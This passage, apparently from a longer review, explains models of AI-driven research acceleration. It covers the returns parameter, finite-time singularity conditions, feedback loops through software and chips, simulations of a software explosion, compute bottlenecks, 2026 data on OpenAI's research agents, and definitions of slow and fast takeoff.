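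That ratio is the returns parameter, r. To see why it counts doublings, divide Jones's equation by A, so that the left side becomes the growth rate of technology. The right side becomes δ × L^λ × A^(−β). This stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L, which means that each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of technology. If doubling the researchers makes software four times as efficient, for example, r is 2. (Experts disagree widely about its real value, which Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame on flawed data and models.)

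*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the threshold with a simple system that reinvests a tenth of its output. From 200 units of input it produces 20 units of output and puts 2 back, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. When inputs reach 400, the system must produce 40 units, double its earlier output, to keep growing at 1 per cent. If it produces 50, it puts 5 back and growth rises to 1.25 per cent.

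They think human history worked like this for a long time. More people grew more food and came up with better ways to farm, so the population could double again sooner. By their rough figures, five successive doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

The exponent and the returns parameter pass 1 together, but they are different numbers, and papers use the letter r for both. Ord uses r for the exponent, here called p, while Davidson and his co-authors use it for the returns parameter, λ/β. With r as λ/β, p = 1 + β(r − 1). The table shows how much p and r can differ when λ is 0.6.

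| β | Exponent p | Returns r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 81% as long |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 93% as long |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | equally long |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 152% as long |

Reading the 2 in the top row as an exponent would wrongly imply that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which would be a much faster explosion than the row describes.

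In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for the fact that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and assume that the computing power for experiments doesn't grow. This weakens the effect of extra AI researchers, so they multiply λ by a further fraction, α. (They call the product p, which is different from the earlier uses of p.) At their central values, λα = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the last, so progress accelerates only slightly with each doubling.

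They also assume that software can improve only up to a ceiling. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows for the rest. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three-quarters of the doublings. A higher starting r therefore makes the acceleration both stronger and longer.

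Feedback exists in all these cases, even when r is far below 1. Some writers call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth or needs no people. Because usage varies, two METR researchers and seven other economists decided not to use the term in a technical sense (METR, 2026). They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

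### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the models so far, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. These models raise A to a power, which is convenient, but the rate of improvement could depend on A in some other way, which he writes as f(A). A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A). The sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is the time until the singularity, which happens only if the sum is finite.

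His main example is dA/dt = A × log(A). This formula could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Starting from 2, capability would reach about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It would keep growing faster than any exponential but remain finite on every date. Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get infinite knowledge out of a finite world.

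Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and never reach infinity.

Ord admits that formulas such as A × log(A) fall within a narrow range, and that growth would leave that range if ideas became slightly harder to find. His stronger argument is that improvement comes in rounds, because a laboratory can't use a better model for research until people or AIs have designed, trained and tested it.

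Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3 million. With the same numbers and an exponent of 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when capability in the version with rounds has only doubled. If all rounds take equally long, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability always remains finite.

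That leaves the length of the rounds, the generation time. Write Tₙ for the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- **The times add up to a finite total:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞
- **The gains add up without limit:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞

The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite gain, capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays bounded. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and their gains raise capability past every level.

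Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time only if the generation time falls fast enough. If round n takes 1/n years, the generation time approaches zero but the total time is still infinite, whereas the total is finite if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years. Very large gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly, as Ord illustrates with two extreme cases.

In one case, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, just over two years in, it is a number with 620 digits. It still never becomes infinite in finite time, so there is no singularity. In the other case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability reaches infinity at about year 101, but by year 50 it has risen only about 69 above its starting level. The case without a singularity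 would be far more alarming to live through, so whether a curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to how dangerous the next few years on it would be.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996. It assumes that the AI researchers run on the computers they speed up, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and computing speed reaches infinity at year 4.

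Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the speed-up needn't be exponential. If generation n of the machines works n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, then 6 months, then under 3 months, and add up to about 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Both results require rounds that eventually last seconds, then microseconds. Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months.

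| Doublings completed | Total gain | Date without a floor | Date with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4-fold | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | 8-fold | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16-fold | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32-fold | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | Year 3.996 | Year 5.25 |
| 20 | About a million-fold | Two minutes before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

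At year 4, computing speed has risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. From then on it grows exponentially, 16-fold every year. Without feedback, it would have risen only 4-fold by year 4. The floor makes no difference until late in the fourth year, so someone watching the first four doublings couldn't tell whether it existed.

Ord thinks there is very likely some limit to how short each round of improvement can get. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. A better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He sketches an explosion in which growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much steeper exponential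 when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

A floor doesn't always bring growth back to an exponential, as it does here, where every round gives one doubling. If the gain per round also increases, growth stays faster than exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works this out for a version of Jones's equation in which better AI starts contributing to research only after a fixed delay. No value of r then produces a singularity. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of A, which is roughly the number of digits in it, is eventually multiplied by r in every delay period. With r = 1.2 and a delay of three months, the number of digits would double about once a year. With a delay of a year, that would take almost four years. Halving the delay has the same long-run effect as squaring r. (The proof covers only feedback that has to wait, so a loop that also had an instantaneous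 channel could behave differently.)

Walsh's objection that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another is weaker against singularities, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

Some measures, however, can reach infinity without the AI having unlimited ability. An AI that gets 99 per cent of tasks right makes one mistake in a hundred on average, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes one in a thousand. If it gets everything right, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success, is somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still be bad at learning from few examples or at being creative.

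Both conditions in his theorem concern infinitely many rounds, so he also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an approaching singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. A returns parameter above 1 is limited evidence. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. In its model, small improvements amplify themselves once the feedback passes a threshold of 1, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. The delay determines how soon anyone can see this happening. The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a laboratory has passed the threshold. A laboratory that doubled its human staff every year could progress quickly with hardly any feedback, while one just past the threshold, with long delays, might look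 unremarkable for some time.

### Three loops with different delays

AI can improve AI through better software, better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate feedback loops. The last column of the table gives its rough estimates of how much each loop could raise "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

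| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research on designing and making chips | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Building factories: years | 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

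The delays matter a lot even when each round brings the same gain. If every round doubled capability, six years would multiply it by almost 17 million with three-month rounds, by 64 with one-year rounds and by 4 with three-year rounds.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate the training data themselves. Chip research comes next, since much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots. These delays might shrink as AI improves, for instance if it finds quicker ways to build a factory, but the factory must still be built before it can produce anything.

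Davidson and colleagues show that a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself can still contribute to an explosion, because the returns from different loops add up. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. If doubling the research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip quality 0.6 times, it doubles effective compute 1.3 times, so the two loops accelerate together even though each would fade alone. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent with chip technology as well and 90 per cent when chip production is also included.

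The sum applies only over periods long enough for the slower loop to feed back. If a laboratory's software loop had returns of 0.7, its progress would slow for many months before better chips arrived.

Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which acceleration requires all three loops, so progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only after years of building. In its bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousand-fold and then slows down, until the loops that involve hardware bring a second acceleration. A slowdown after an early burst would therefore not show that the whole process was over.

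### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Jones's equation becomes explosive only because L = C × A, which treats doubling the efficiency of software as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Ord notes that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden include gains in intelligence by converting them into extra copies. If a more intelligent model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count its software as having doubled.

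Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring all research on one scale. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to large numbers of copies of a mediocre AI.

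He therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so an abundance of code can't fully make up for a shortage of good research questions.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks it can't do limit the acceleration. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantity, so that people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. If no task can make up for any other, Thorstad's tenfold limit applies. If tasks can partly replace one another, with the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. That allows an enormous acceleration, but only greater capability can raise the limit.

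If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a company's supply of AI labour limits its progress. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. As AI learns to do more of the tasks, the company can spread that computing power over them, but its total output can never exceed the work of 2,000 researchers. A workforce of fixed size can't sustain even exponential progress while ideas get harder to find.

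Tadepalli turns each failure into a condition. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent, let μ be the percentage by which the share of tasks only people can do then shrinks, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An intelligence explosion driven by software requires two returns parameters to be above 1:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
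- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

With η = 1, the efficiency condition is λ/β > 1, as in the older model. Tadepalli's model adds the capability condition, and in the long run the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If efficiency had returns of 3 and capability had returns of 0.8, the older model would predict an explosion, while in Tadepalli's model progress would eventually slow down. He estimates from recent data that efficiency returns are only just above 1 and capability returns are well above 1, so he thinks efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

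Tadepalli's terms differ from everyday use, which affects this conclusion. An AI that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, because it could already write code. So does an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research projects. In his model, quantity can therefore still replace quality within a single task, and some number of students could again match Radford's talent for picking the right experiment. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research, which some other forecasts rely on. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

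Tadepalli's model is also unsuited to a laboratory without people, because it assumes that some tasks always remain that only people can do. Davidson and Houlden start from full automation, where there are no such tasks and the capability condition does not apply. A laboratory that failed Tadepalli's capability condition might never reach that stage.

When both of Tadepalli's conditions hold, his equations also reach infinity in finite time. That result depends on better AI contributing to research as soon as it exists. If each round of improvement had to take at least three months, Ord's theorem would rule this out, though progress could still accelerate.

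## How strong the self-improvement loop is in practice

Whether AI software meets these conditions depends mainly on r. Researchers have to estimate r from past progress by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Tadepalli estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second, so r is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress steady. The table compares this with the other estimates he collected.

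| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields of AI and computer science | None | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for a software explosion | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The first three rows come from researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied chess programs in 2024. The progress of these programs is easy to measure, but a program that plays one game may be a poor guide to language models. Ho and Whitfill made the other two estimates in 2025. Their estimate for language models covers the relevant technology, but it ranges from barely any acceleration to a great deal.

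The fourth row comes from Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought. They compared the pace of software improvement in several fields with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. The main weakness of this method is that computing power was growing too. If the added computing power produced some of the progress, dividing all of the progress by the growth in researchers overstates r.

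The efficiency of AI is also hard to measure. According to one of Tadepalli's sources, the computing power needed to run a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. According to another, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Combined with his figure for staff growth, the first rate gives an r of about 1.4 and the second about 1.2.

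A third source, by Gundlach and colleagues, implies a much lower r. They retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get bigger contributed a 2,700-fold gain. The rest contributed only 2.6-fold, or about 9 per cent a year, which would put r near 0.1 and make a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips look almost impossible. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because laboratories already train models large enough to benefit from the changes that depend on scale, but it shows how much of the past progress may have depended on growth in computing power.

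Tadepalli pooled these estimates and ran his model 200,000 times with different values for each uncertain quantity. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. It never occurred in the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that better data on efficiency would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on everything else combined.

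Other sectors of the economy could strengthen the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, with higher output funding more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, assumes full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, and reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Its weakness is that it starts with software research already automated. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but this leaves open how fast AI will take them over.

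### A simulated software explosion

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would follow once AI can do all AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power then stays fixed. Three quantities largely determine the result:

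- **The initial speed-up:** how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Their range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns parameter:** r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software:** how much more efficient AI could become before no further improvement is possible. Their range is a million-fold to ten quadrillion-fold, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

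Davidson and Houlden's evidence for the initial speed-up includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated the gains from each source separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to 28 times. A simple formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI might already have made the easier improvements.

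For the returns parameter, they began with an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines that make new methods possible | 1.7 |
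| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, so a single adjustment can change the conclusion. The first adjustment doubles r. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Without this adjustment, the final estimate would be 0.6 and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

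Estimating the distance to the limits involves even more guesswork. By their rough figures, training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. This suggests room for improvement, and they think AI could go well beyond the brain's efficiency, for example by learning from better material. But the largest gain in training efficiency they found over any period was about a hundred-fold, for the language model GPT-2 over three years.

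They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges, and got the following probabilities.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The researchers attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Their simulation holds computing power fixed, so software has to make six years of its usual progress to deliver three years of overall progress.

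The 57 per cent therefore depends very little on acceleration. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, any initial speed-up above 6 would produce three years of progress within a year. On the logarithmic scale that Davidson and Houlden use, about 60 per cent of their range lies above 6, so someone who rejected the intelligence explosion but accepted their range for the initial speed-up would arrive at nearly the same figure. But ten years of progress in four months would take a 60-fold speed-up at a constant pace. That is outside their range, so all of the 12 per cent comes from runs in which progress accelerates.

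The simulation also leaves out any pause to check that the new systems are safe, which would slow progress, and the chips a real company would probably keep adding, which would speed it up. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers.

### Can AI labour make up for scarce computing power?

If a laboratory had 900 times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. The severity of this bottleneck depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments, which is called the elasticity of substitution.

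Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. The table shows how much this assumption matters, using a standard formula with equal weights on labour and computing power, and with computing power held fixed.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
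| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 2 | 240 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company runs. At 0.8, the initial speed-up could still be large, but no feedback loop through labour alone could push research effort past 16 times its starting level.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the records of leading AI companies. They found that labour and computing power replace each other easily in one version of their model but hardly at all in the other, where the scarcer of the two limits research.

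The answers conflict because the two versions measure experiments differently. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought much more of it per researcher, which looks as if computing power easily substitutes for researchers. But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current model, each experiment became more expensive, and the extra computing power bought few additional ones. The dispute is therefore partly about whether discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones.

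Davidson and Houlden give a reason to think software could keep improving even if large experiments are essential. It has kept improving in recent years, although the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford hasn't risen much. But growth in computing power for small experiments may have helped, and that growth would stop in their scenario. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the data developers need to train new models could also be a constraint.

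Surveys offer only indirect evidence. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought they would work 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which suggests that they could adapt fairly well. In 2026 OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. They evidently valued a given percentage of computing power more than the same percentage of colleagues. But neither survey can show what would happen if labour increased 900-fold and computing power stayed the same.

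Past data can't settle this either, because companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time, so Ho and Whitfill called for direct experiments. A laboratory could give similar teams the same AI agents but different amounts of computing power, and compare how much each team improved a model. If the teams with little computing power soon stopped making progress, however many agents they had, computing power would be a real bottleneck.

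### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are particular tasks, so they overlap.

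| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

An agent that reliably monitors a run saves a researcher from watching a screen, but may do little to shorten the run. If a project needs new code for running the model, the agent's weakest skill could determine when the project finishes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that tasks AI can't do may take up more of the researchers' time and hold back progress.

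The rise since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) noted that changes in those choices may explain part of it. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to give them more suitable tasks, and understate it if researchers grew more confident and handed over harder ones.

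In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In METR's tests early in 2026, AI succeeded about half the time on tasks of about twelve hours, whereas in October OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring neat tasks with answers that a computer can check. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October. The delegation problem weakens this last finding, since a harder mix of tasks would make progress look slower. It does less to explain the size of the gap, which is consistent with the poor results OpenAI reports for complicated code.

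Benchmarks show how far AI has come in engineering. Clark describes an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, AI agents tried to improve small models through further training. In spring 2026 the models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, while those trained by human experts scored 51 per cent.

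New ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

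### Choosing the right experiment

OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. Taste matters when computing power is short, because someone who picks better experiments needs to run fewer of them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability on eight AI research problems. The AI under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, but the same separate AI wrote the code in every run, so a model could not score well merely by being a good programmer. Each run could use one high-end graphics chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

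Each model's score was based on how much computing time it needed to match the expert. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scored 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert. Since December 2025, the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

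The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end of a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours making tiny improvements, a model that is only slightly better can pass the expert's final result many hours earlier. The faster trend may therefore exaggerate how quickly AI's research ability is growing, although saving half the computing time is valuable in itself.

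Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. The probability that improvements in taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present these figures as an illustration, which assumes that their result holds for research at leading laboratories and that the trend continues.

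There are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over completely to research on the largest models. The problems gave quick feedback and had scores that a computer could calculate, while experiments on those models are slow and expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn also supplied the problems, so they didn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. This largely reconciles their result with the complaints at OpenAI, because an AI can be better than an expert at finding the next experiment for a given problem and still be worse at deciding what the laboratory should work on.

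### From finished tasks to faster progress

An AI that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily make researchers faster. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

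Those developers used tools that are now well out of date. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, developers returning from the first trial finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. In February 2026, METR announced that it would change the design because many developers were withholding tasks from the trial that they were no longer willing to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the measured speed-up was too low. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar difficulty in METR's tests of the models themselves.

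The first trial is still a reason to be wary of users' impressions. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. These researchers have used far better tools than the developers in METR's trial had, and they are probably right that the tools help. But their preference doesn't measure how much faster they work.

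When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less than they do. Suppose agents complete 46 per cent of the tasks that make up half of a researcher's working time, and checking their work takes no time. The researcher saves 23 per cent of the day and works about 30 per cent faster. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, software progress would be 14 per cent faster under Davidson and Houlden's formula. Since they attribute only half of AI progress to software, overall progress would speed up by about 7 per cent. The gain could be larger because agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done, but time spent correcting their mistakes would reduce it.

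OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast between activity and progress. In October each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report. Epoch AI's estimate, which goes back to late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, and some of the difference may come from the different periods and versions of the index. So far, the comparison gives no sign that progress has sped up in proportion to the agents' hours. This doesn't show that the extra work achieved little, because much of the agents' recent work will affect only future models.

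Models of an intelligence explosion depend on r, which describes how much faster software improves when research effort increases and computing power doesn't. OpenAI's task results help estimate what share of research AI can take over, and METR's trials measure how AI affects people's speed. TasteVal suggests how much more progress a fixed supply of chips could yield with better choices, but none of these sources measures r.

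The historical estimates of r have a corresponding gap, because they come from years in which companies expanded their human staff and their computing power together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside such steady growth among the things researchers still need to measure. Agents' working hours are now rising much faster than staff numbers, so laboratories may be able to measure for the first time what extra AI labour adds. They would have to control for computing power. Help Net Security reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but researchers were using Codex more and getting more chips at the same time.

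## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and whether progress jumps

A laboratory that measured its own returns parameter would learn whether its progress was speeding up. Forecasters could still disagree about whether to call that progress a fast takeoff, because some measure takeoff from when AI reaches human level and others from when it begins to change the economy.

### Three ways to time a takeoff

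In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most writers now use "fast" more loosely, for anything up to about a year.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. The table converts these doubling times into annual growth.

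| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, and China averaged about 10 per cent during its long boom. So even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than any large economy has sustained.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a slow takeoff could also feel sudden. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year.

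| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years it rises from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling, and a little ordinary growth in human output, which the table leaves out, would take it past double. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, although annual growth rises from 2 to 100 per cent in four years. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would double within a year once AI's output reached an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by only about 12 per cent in the four years before, so the takeoff would be fast. Takeoff changes from slow to fast when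 AI's output grows slightly more than threefold a year.

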